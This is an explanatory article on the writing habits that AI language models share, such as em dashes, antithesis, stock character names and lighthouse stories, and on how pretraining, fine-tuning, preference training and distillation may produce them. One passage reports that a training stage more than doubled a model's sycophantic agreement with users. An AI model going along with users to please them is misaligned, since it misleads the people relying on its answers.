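# Shared writing habits of AI language models: what they are and where they come from

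## How a language model gets its style, and four explanations for the shared habits

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting text piece by piece. Models from different companies share a set of writing habits. They overuse the em dash and antithesis ("not X but Y"). Their stories reuse a few character names and tend to have tidy, hopeful endings. Such habits are called tics, meaning words, marks, phrases or plot elements that a model uses far more often than comparable human writers do. Companies train their models separately and mostly in private, so the resemblance needs explaining. The proposed explanations involve different steps in how developers make a model.

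The following invented passage imitates what current models write when a user asks for a story and gives no further instructions. The letters mark the tics.

> Elias (a) had kept the lighthouse (b) for thirty-one years. That evening a shimmer of light (c) crossed the water, and the quiet felt profoundly (d) old. It wasn't loneliness, it was listening (e). He unwrapped the clockmaker's parcel — small, brass, still ticking (f) — and wound the key. Far out, a ship answered. Elias smiled. Whatever the morning brought, he would keep the lamp lit (g).

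| Mark | Tic |
|---|---|
| a | Stock character name |
| b | Stock setting and trade (the clockmaker is another) |
| c | Sensory cliché |
| d | Intensifier |
| e | Antithesis |
| f | Em dashes |
| g | Hopeful ending |

Labels (a), (c), (d) and (e) follow a classification by Paech and colleagues. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses the same classification to study names in 44,782 generated stories. The lighthouse example comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which found a lighthouse in just over half of 20,000 stories collected from four models.

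No single sentence in the passage proves anything, because a habit shows only in counts over a lot of text. *It's Not Just X. It's Y*, a Cybernetic Forests essay defending antithesis, points out that John F. Kennedy used the device in "ask not what your country can do for you."

### From text predictor to assistant

In the first stage of training, a developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the web, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts a neural network until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. To write, the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its data and recipe for every step of training its Olmo 3 models, so they are the clearest example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo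 3* that the first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

The product is a base model, which continues a text in the style of that text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later steps, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

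Style can already enter here, from the human genres in the collection and from any AI-written pages among them. Developers also add some AI-written text on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues followed the main training run with 100 billion tokens of selected text, including instruction examples and thinking traces (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering). So a "base" model has not necessarily been trained only on human prose.

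Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, using the same next-token objective as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 prompts in the SFT set for OLMo 2, the previous generation of the institute's models. The model learns to answer in the form and tone of the examples, so it picks up the style of whoever wrote them, which is often another model. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, include model-written examples with long thinking traces.

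The model is then trained on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Either a person or a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, marks each pair. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines four open collections. People judged about 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 and 22,000 in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 judged the 61,000 in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o the 270,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture. Across these four sets, model judgments outnumber human ones by more than ten to one. The large companies do not publish their preference data, and the proportion there could be quite different.

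Developers use such pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score *r*. The usual fit, the Bradley–Terry rule, ties scores to choices:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that scores 0.5 higher has about a 62% chance of winning. The data record which answer won but not why. If answers with an antithesis win slightly more often than equally good answers without one, the best fit adds a small amount to an answer's score for containing an antithesis.

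In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In Olmo 3's version, the credit for each answer is its score minus the group's average, and it applies equally to every token in the answer, so style is reinforced along with content, whatever does the scoring. If four answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.65, so the last answer gets +0.15 and the others get −0.05 each. If the last answer scored 0.8 because it explained something clearly, and it also happened to contain two em dashes, the update makes the em dashes more likely too. Over thousands of prompts, chance associations like this should cancel out, but features that regularly accompany high scores are reinforced, sometimes far more strongly than the original preference would suggest.

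A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The model learns from any systematic difference between the two sides, including differences that no rater had in mind. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues used pairs that nobody had rated. They took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model, and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, expecting the difference in ability to provide the useful signal. Training on such pairs had other effects too, at least in the 7B chat model, which was trained on 125,000 of them and 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement (going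 along with the user) more than doubled at the DPO stage. Training on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone produced more of it than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

RL also works without preference data. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, which developers call RL with verifiable rewards. A program can't check open-ended writing this way, so a model scores it instead. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B score chat answers between 0 and 1, some against a reference answer and some without one. Chat made up about a fifth of the 104,869 prompts in the RL set for the reasoning models.

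Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for training models on creative and other open-ended writing, the judge scores each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with each of five judges, and test scores varied substantially depending on the judge. They measured the quality of answers and not their style, but the choice of judge presumably affects style too.

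The Cybernetic Forests essay suggests that "it's not X, it's Y" may come from training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. In this explanation, a model that works towards an answer in words has to reject wrong guesses on the way, and training reinforces the wording of the attempts that succeed. The essay offers no measurements, and a small test by Zamaraeva and colleagues goes against it. They had Tülu 3 8B write research papers at three points in its training, and it used "rather than" no more often after the verifiable-reward stage than after supervised fine-tuning. But that model hardly shows the habit at any stage, so the test is weak evidence about the commercial models that do.

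### Four explanations and a plain alternative

Human raters who compared answers may have chosen the ones containing the habit somewhat more often, and preference training would then have taught models to use it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others that finds that annotators favour text that sounds familiar, a typicality bias that pulls the output towards a safe average. In *Artificial Epanorthosis* (epanorthosis is the Greek name for a speaker's self-correction), Boggia (2026) argues that raters reward answers that sound confident, as "this is not a course, it is a journey" does. Boggia concedes that this is an inference from research on single words.

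A machine scorer, either a model judge or a reward model, may have rated the habit highly, whether or not people would have. This explanation covers preferences that the scorer introduces or exaggerates, as with the goblins that turned up in the output of OpenAI's models. If a reward model accurately reproduces human raters' preferences, the habit falls under the human explanation instead.

The model may have copied the habit from another model's output. This is called distillation, and it can happen in SFT or through the chosen answers in preference pairs, as with the Qwen answers in Olmo 3's training data. The model can learn the habit this way even if nobody likes it, because it is part of the answers the model is trained on.

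The model may instead have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web. This is called contamination, the unplanned entry of such text into training data. Unlike distillation, contamination comes from a source the developer did not choose. It mainly affects the base model.

A simpler explanation is that models inherit their habits from the human genres they are trained on. Boggia points to sales copy, landing pages and motivational posts, which are full of emphatic corrections. For the em dash, Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, blames markdown, the plain-text formatting code used on GitHub and many forums, which marks boundaries with dashes. But a model that only reproduced human usage would match human rates, so something else must carry a genre's habits into other writing, such as from a landing page into a reply to a colleague. Even that would not explain some tics, such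 as the name "Elias", which no large human genre is known to use as often as the generated stories do. Hamilton and Mimno found it 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels, 4.0 times in the web fiction used to train the Olmo 3 base model, and 2,428 times in those stories.

The accounts make different predictions about evidence that researchers can collect.

| Explanation | Base models | Models of different dates | Different developers | Preference data |
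|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters liked it | Near the human rate | Starts with preference training, then fairly steady | Similar wherever raters have similar tastes | People choose answers with the habit more often than answers without it |
| A model judge or reward model scored it highly | Near the human rate | Jumps when a developer changes its scorer | Models group by scorer | Machine verdicts favour it, and human ones need not |
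| Copied from another model | Near the human rate, unless the developer mixed in model output early | Follows the source model, with a delay | Copy resembles source, down to arbitrary details such as names | Common in whatever the source model wrote, on either side of the pair |
| Picked up from AI-written web text | Above the human rate, in recent base models only | Rises with the date of the training text | Small differences, since developers collect much the same web | No lean needed |
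| Inherited from human genres | At the source genre's rate, in old and new models alike | No trend | Small differences | No lean needed |

The base-model column best distinguishes the explanations, but it is the hardest to fill in because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release base models. Freeburg, for example, could compare models before and after tuning only in Meta's Llama family, whose tuned versions use no em dashes.

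The last column gives Zamaraeva and colleagues' estimate of how the presence of "rather than" changes the odds that an answer wins. In HelpSteer2, where people judged, the odds ratio was 1.37, which turns an even contest into roughly 58 to 42. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged, it was 0.99, or essentially no effect. For this phrase, the two datasets support human raters as the source of the habit more than the AI judge. The estimate controls only for length, however, so answers with "rather than" may have been better in other ways.

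### How the explanations combine

A habit can spread in a different way from how it began. Human raters at one company might slightly prefer antithesis, for example, and its model might then overuse it. A second company that fine-tunes on that model's answers could pick up the habit even if none of its own raters preferred it. Users of both models then publish what they generate, and that text enters the web data used to train later base models across the industry. Nobody has documented this whole chain for a single habit, but each step is plausible. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect the last step to happen in scientific prose, since the construction has spread to papers published under human names and future models will learn from those papers.

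Freeburg combines two accounts of the em dash, in which the training text creates a weak tendency and each developer's post-training strengthens or weakens it. The lighthouse stories seem to have a combined cause too. In Olmo 3's post-training data, Hamilton and Mimno found their eleven marker words (Elias, lighthouse, clockmaker and so on) in under 4% of the stories, yet 88.3% of generated stories contain at least one. The share of stories with a marker word rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. That would fit a weak initial tendency that preference training strengthened, though they did not run the training experiment that could confirm it.

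The table is harder to interpret when a habit has more than one cause. A habit that began with raters and then spread to the web will appear in a 2026 base model, so finding it there is no longer evidence against the rater explanation. Older base models are better evidence. If a base model trained on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 already overuses a device, AI-written web text is unlikely to be the source. If it doesn't, inheritance from human genres can't explain the habit without some later step.

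### Rates and baselines

All of these comparisons rely on counts, usually the number of occurrences per 1,000 words. In February and March 2026, Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, and GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, or one every 94 words. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, produced 1.43 on the same task, so a rate means little without the model and the date. Rarer features are counted over more words, with names usually counted per million and antitheses, in Boggia's work, per 10,000.

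GPT-4.1's rate of 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words is 3.3 times the mean of 3.23 in Freeburg's human sample, which consists of eight published essays totaling 57,232 words. The comparison depends heavily on the writer, since GPT-4.1's rate is 32 times that of the essay with the lowest rate (0.33) but only about 0.6 times that of the essay with the highest (17.12). With only eight essays, the mean could have been quite different if Freeburg had picked others.

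Genre can reverse the result. Boggia counted emphatic antithesis in human texts and in texts by three Claude models. The models used it more often than people in speeches (33.5 versus 14.9 times per 10,000 words) but less often in informal question-and-answer writing (1.3 versus 8.2). A single figure for "human writing" would have hidden both differences. The study is small, its human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Boggia notes that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

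The apparent strength of a habit also depends on when the human text used for comparison was written. Zamaraeva and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write natural language processing papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For papers from 2019, the human originals used "rather than" 0.07 times per 1,000 words and Opus used it 0.75 times, about ten times as often. For papers from 2026, the rates were 1.11 for the originals and 1.03 for Opus, so by that comparison Opus does not overuse the phrase. The most likely reason is that many of the 2026 authors wrote with a model's help, though nobody can verify this paper by paper. Text from before late 2022 is therefore a safer baseline.

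Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, argues that a suspicious reader should compare a text with the same author's earlier writing, since some people used the dash heavily long before ChatGPT. That seems like the right baseline for judging one person's prose, but it doesn't help with a model, whose only earlier writing is its predecessors'.

Finally, the counting method can distort a comparison, because researchers mostly find constructions by pattern matching, which also picks up text that only looks like the construction. Zamaraeva and colleagues' search for "X, not Y" found 0.049 matches per 1,000 words in the 2019 papers and 0.201 in the 2026 papers, a fourfold rise. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, checked samples of the matches, it found that only 38% of the 2019 matches were real antitheses, compared with 94% of the 2026 matches. After correcting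 for this, the rates are about 0.019 and 0.189, a tenfold rise.

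## How often models use these phrases compared with people

In most large comparisons of model and human prose, researchers take a set of human texts, have models write on the same topics, and count how often each word or pattern occurs in the two sets. Matching the topics keeps differences in subject from being mistaken for differences in style.

The largest of these comparisons comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) took 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT's release and had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write an article on every topic, 90,000 in all. The models saw only summaries of the originals, so they couldn't copy the wording, according to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*. Every model got the same fixed prompt. Franzen (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes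 99% less often and sounds more human* that the prompt did not ask for a human style or warn against known tics.

Druck searched for "tells", which he defines as words, phrases of two or three words, and frames (patterns with a gap, such as "why _ matters") that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers and that pass a minimum frequency. He found nearly 13,000. Many are minor, because twice the human rate is a low threshold. Graphite, a marketing firm, published the study on its own website without peer review, and research like this is also publicity for the firm. Graphite offers the articles and the list of tells for download, so anyone can repeat the counts.

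### Em dashes by model version

Graphite's em-dash figures come from the September study and from its second *AI Tells* (2026), an update of 1 October that added Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT-5 figure is an approximation calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Em dashes in web articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 to 3 times the human rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.12 times the human rate |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.92 per 1,000 words, similar to the human rate |
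| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 per 1,000 words |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Much lower than the human rate |

Opus 5.5 used about one em dash per 67,000 words. By October 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study used em dashes far less often than people did before ChatGPT.

How often a model uses em dashes depends heavily on the task. Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, counted punctuation in the answers Claude models gave there in August and September 2026. *AI 写作特征减少* (Yang, 2026) reports that Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in those answers, about five times its rate in Graphite's articles, while Opus 5.5 used 0.8. Semicolons fell from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words between the two versions. Arena's and Graphite's counts both show em dashes falling by about 95% or more, so the fall is well supported. The finding that Opus 5 used them about as often as people do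 applies only to web articles.

Counts of everyday conversations have a different weakness. beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for* describes a collection that the Washington Post compiled from chats users had made public through shareable links, so people chose which ones to share. According to *chatgpt usage*, the chats also date from June 2024 onwards, so a single rate for the whole collection would average over several versions of the model.

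### Antithesis and other phrases

Graphite calls phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" corrective framing, which is roughly antithesis. The table lists Graphite's rates for this and for other patterns that stand out in one family of models.

| Model | Pattern | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrective framing, all phrases together | 12 |
| Claude | "Less X, more Y" comparisons | 82 |
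| Claude Opus 5 | "less like a _ and more like" | 105 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "is more than a _ it" | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "rather than simply" | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters" | 116 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" | 13 |

The largest multiples are the least reliable, because they belong to phrases that people hardly ever write. If a phrase occurs 250 times in a model's articles, at 100 times the human rate, it occurs only two or three times in the same amount of human text, and two more human uses would cut the multiple almost in half. Astra's multiple of 12 is more reliable because it pools many phrases, including some that are common in human writing, like "rather than". Since those phrases are common, a twelvefold excess probably adds more antitheses than a hundredfold excess of a rare phrase. Astra's multiple is also close to the tenfold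 excess of "rather than" that Opus 5.5 showed against research papers from 2019.

Graphite also measured "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, which a word search can't find. It had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 of the topics from 0 to 100. Human articles averaged 6.65, Astra's 7.91, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as high as Opus 5. The judge did not know who had written each article, according to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*. A model may still be a poor judge of flourish, but Opus 5 did not favour its own work here, since it rated its own articles as more mannered than those of Opus 5.5 or Astra.

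### The Economist's test on its own articles

Graphite's results depend on which web articles it picked. The Economist used a baseline it knew better, its own journalism. In July 2026 it had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (made by Elon Musk's xAI) write versions of its articles without access to the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. The magazine described the test in *How to spot AI writing*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. To avoid mistaking its house style for human style, it also checked the model texts against reporting from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and against hit novels from 1950 to 2022.

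ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all used more long and abstract words than the human writers, such as "significant" and "consequences", and more nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". This was strongest in Gemini and Claude. All four chatbots wrote longer sentences with fewer commas and semicolons, and "and" was the word they overused most. ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three more often than the human writers, Gemini or Grok did. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or the other chatbots.

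The article gives few rates and does not say which version of each chatbot it tested, so its finding on Claude's em dashes can't be compared with Graphite's figures for Opus 5. The chatbots worked from AI-written summaries, which may have supplied some of the abstract words but are less likely to explain the sentence length or the antitheses.

The Economist concluded that AI writing becomes more like human prose with each update. Graphite's data support this for Claude but not for OpenAI's models. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the share of each word *w* in two collections of text, *P* and *Q*, with the average of the two, *M*:

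$$JSD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The result is 0 if both collections use every word equally often, and it rises as their word frequencies differ more. Compared with the human articles, Opus 5 scored 0.064 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.052. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.101 and its successor, Astra, scored 0.109. Astra was also further from human writing than the much older GPT-4.1.

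The divergence measure ignores word order, so an antithesis made of ordinary words hardly affects it. A model's vocabulary can therefore become more like people's while most of its tells remain. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, divergence fell by 19%, but the number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548.

### Grammar and sentence length

Linguists have compared models with people on grammar rather than individual phrases. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed New York Times articles and imitations of them by six models. They used the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists wrote by hand and that a computer can apply to a sentence. It labels every phrase with a construction type and every word with a lexical type, which is more detailed than "noun" or "verb". For example,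 the lexical type of "said" records that it can take a whole clause after it. The researchers then compared how often each type occurred.

The six models were early base models: four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, plus Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The human writers used a wider range of constructions than the models but a narrower range of lexical types. They also differed more from one another than from any of the models, so the models wrote something like an average of the human writers.

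Several of the same researchers then repeated the exercise with newer models that had been through post-training. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 the headlines and first three words of New York Times articles from early 2025, and asked for the opening paragraph. They measured variety mainly with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

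$$H' = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of each grammatical type. If a text used four types equally often, the index would be 1.39. If one type made up 85% of the text and the other three 5% each, the index would be 0.59.

Writing in the New York Times hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models used less varied constructions and lexical types than the older ones. The drop was larger for lexical types, where the older models had been more varied than the human writers. The newer models also used a narrower range of punctuation. GPT-4o in particular produced very few em dashes, semicolons or quotations, all of which journalists use often.

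Sentence length changed most clearly. Tokens here are roughly words and punctuation marks.

| Writer | Mean sentence length, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Six base models, 2023 | 18.2 to 19.4 | 35% to 39% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Six tuned models, 2025 | 25.6 to 29.9 | 1% to 4% |

About one in three sentences that people write is short. The base models wrote short sentences slightly more often, and the tuned models almost never did. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models' longer sentences were easier for the grammar to analyse than the human ones, so the models added length without adding much complexity. Gude and colleagues link part of the change to missing detail, since the newer models left out names, dates and quantities that a reporter would include.

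Post-training may not be the only cause of these differences, because the prompts also differed. The base models continued a text, while the tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of "two-three" sentences. That limit may have encouraged longer sentences. Mistral 7B offers the closest comparison, since both generations include a model of that name and size. Its mean sentence length grew from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. But the two models also differ in version and prompt, so the effect of tuning alone remains unknown.

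*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring how varied a set of texts is, compares about 800 human and 800 model essays on the same topics. The model essays varied about as much in meaning as the human ones, with an average distance between two essays of 0.824 for models and 0.825 for people. They varied much less in style, where the average distance was 0.089 for models and 0.348 for people.

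*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) tested how well grammar alone separates model text from human text. It measured the rates of a standard list of grammatical forms, then used linear discriminant analysis to find the weighted combinations that best separated three groups: student reports from before language models, expert writing and model output. The resulting classifier sorted 99.46% of unseen texts correctly. Most of the separation was along one dimension, on which student and expert prose were closer to each other than either was to model text. The accuracy is high partly because every text was about statistics and the classifier had seen examples of all three groups, and it would probably fall on unfamiliar genres or models.

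### Shared habits and family habits

Some of these features appear in every developer's models. In The Economist's test, all four chatbots wrote long sentences with abstract words, and in Gude and colleagues' study, all six newer models wrote few short sentences. But both tests used news writing. Opus 5.5 averaged only 10 words a sentence in Arena's chat answers, so tuned models may tend to write long sentences only when they write as journalists.

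Individual phrases vary much more between developers. Druck found that 65% of tells occur in only one model family. GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrases such as "not simply", Claude Opus 5 uses superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro uses formal transitions such as "furthermore". The 65% overstates the difference because a phrase counts as a tell only above a cut-off of twice the human rate. If Claude uses a phrase 2.1 times as often as people and Gemini uses it 1.9 times as often, it counts as a tell only for Claude, even though the two models barely differ.

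Other evidence for family styles doesn't depend on a cut-off. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdansk, found that Gemini tends to write "high blood sugar" where ChatGPT writes "blood glucose levels", according to Scientific American. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six models on imitating the style of particular human reviewers. In a plot of the reviews by similarity, each model's reviews still formed their own cluster. Plots of this type can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so this one shows that the models differ but not by how much.

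Antithesis falls between the two groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both overuse it, but with different wordings. The Economist found less of it in Gemini and Grok, and it is not on Graphite's list of Gemini's most distinctive features.

### Turnover between versions

Models now use the best-known tics less often. The Economist found that "delve" no longer appeared unusually often and that "tapestry" had become less common. Graphite tracked eleven familiar features, including formulaic endings and words like "delve" and "landscape". Their average strength fell by 21% to 50% over the versions tested, depending on the model family. Astra uses such well-known tics 29% less often than human writers do.

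The total number of tells has changed much less. For Claude it fell from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5, then barely changed. Astra has around 3,700, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the tells found in either model appear in both. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Ethan Smith, Graphite's chief executive, told Franzen that "each one is different" and that he sees no steady trend in either direction.

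Antithesis has persisted through this turnover. Astra uses corrective framing at 12 times the human rate, though it has dropped most of the vocabulary people associate with AI. In Opus 5.5 the habit takes the form "is more than a _ it", as in "a garden is more than a hobby. It is a refuge". Punto Informatico describes this as a way around a ban on "it's not X, it's Y". The two forms serve the same purpose, but no published evidence shows that Anthropic banned the older one.

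The counts from September and October don't cover the GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, which OpenAI had released by late November 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Counts and causes

Text on the web changes too gradually for AI-written pages to explain why Claude's use of em dashes fell by 99% from one version to the next. Something in Anthropic's training or data selection must have changed, on purpose or as a side effect. Druck suspects that developers test their models for the tics people complain about and train the models to drop those tics, but he told Franzen that this was a guess.

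Even if he is right, we can't tell from the count which training step was responsible. Anthropic could have removed em dashes from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, penalized answers that contain them, or chosen a judge that happened to rate those answers lower. Any of these would produce the same number in Graphite's table.

Comparing finished models with human writers also can't show why antithesis has survived. Developers may have left it alone because fewer users complained about it than about the em dash. It may also be harder to remove, since a short program can find every em dash in a set of training answers but would miss many antitheses and flag ordinary comparisons. Or training may reward antithesis more strongly than it ever rewarded the em dash.

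## Repeated names, settings and hopeful endings in generated stories

The shared habits are most extreme in generated fiction, where some names occur hundreds of times as often as in novels. Names are also easier to trace than phrases, because a program can find every instance of "Elias" in a training set.

### The lighthouse stories

In a May 2026 study, Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for a story and gave no further instructions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7B "Thinking" version of Olmo 3. Each model received five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories averaging 640 words.

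Another model, GPT-5.4 nano, then listed the character names, settings and professions in every story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models had produced. They ranked these by how many stories contained them and cut the list where the counts dropped sharply, which left eleven core words.

| Core word | Share of the 20,000 stories |
|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% |
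| keeper | 48.1% |
| Elias | 26.5% |
| Mara | 16.7% |
| Elara | 13.1% |
| clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor | 1.9% to 6.6% each |

At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Adding the next 50 words on the list raises the figure to 98%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno chose the words because they were common in these stories, which partly guaranteed a high total. For comparison, they counted the same words in 272,600 stories that people had posted to Reddit's writing-prompts forum, which are about as long as the generated ones. At most 1.4% of the Reddit stories contain a core word, and 235 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, mention a lighthouse. People on that forum answer specific prompts, so they have less occasion to invent a lighthouse, but that can hardly account for a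 sixtyfold difference.

The models share the setting much more than they share the names. These are the rates per million words in each model's stories:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

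All four models wrote about lighthouses far more often than people do. But Gemini accounts for most uses of "Elias", GPT for nearly all uses of "Mara" and Olmo for most uses of "Elara", while Claude hardly used any of the three. If the models had simply copied their stories from one source, they should share the names as well as the lighthouses.

### The search through the training data

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the core words in text the models might have learned them from. For published fiction, they used 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, about 287 million words. For training text, they used Olmo 3's data because it is public. The model's first training stage drew on about 3.9 billion documents, 33 million of them labeled "literature". They trained a small classifier to separate fiction from other prose in those documents, then used it again to find the stories in the post-training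 data.

| Word | Novels, per million words | Olmo 3 pretraining fiction | Olmo 3 post-training stories | Olmo's own stories against its post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 17 times |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 4 times |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 61 times |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 71 times |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 194 times |

The last column compares Olmo only with its own training data, which is the fairest test because nobody outside the companies knows what the other three models trained on. In a test on 400 passages, about a quarter of what the classifier labelled fiction was something else, so the true rates in fiction may be somewhat higher than the table shows, but not by enough to close gaps of this size.

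The names "Elara" and "Elias" were already unusually common in Olmo's post-training data, perhaps because other models wrote many of the stories in it. "Elara" is 90 times as common in those stories as in the pretraining fiction, and "Elias" is 13 times as common. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common, and almost all of its excess appears between the post-training data and the finished model's stories.

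The overall share of stories with a core word is harder to explain. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, 3,053 contain a core word, or about one in 26. A model that matched the proportions of its training data would use core words about that often, but they appear in nearly nine out of ten generated stories, and Hamilton and Mimno found that this share differs little between models. This is a problem for every explanation in which a model simply reproduces what it has seen most, whether the text came from human authors, AI-written web pages or another model's answers.

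Frequency in the post-training data could still explain some of the repetition, because the count pools all the stories regardless of what the user asked for. A model asked only to "Write a story" should resemble the answers to similarly bare requests, but much of the post-training fiction answers more specific ones, such as requests for fan fiction about a particular video game. If lighthouse keepers were common in the answers to bare requests, copying might explain more than the total suggests. Hamilton and Mimno did not break the count down by request.

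Supervised fine-tuning supplied 68,674 of the stories, DPO 6,876 and RL 3,408. The share with a core word rises from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in RL. This rise is weak evidence that preference training favours these stories, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers in the DPO pairs. If the rejected answers contain lighthouses just as often, the pairs give the model no reason to write more of them.

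The rise may instead come from differences in the source of the data. Three quarters of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and from sets derived from it. Fewer than 3% of those stories contain a core word. In a set built to teach models to follow several instructions at once, 20.4% of the 1,650 stories do. The later stages may draw more on sets like this one.

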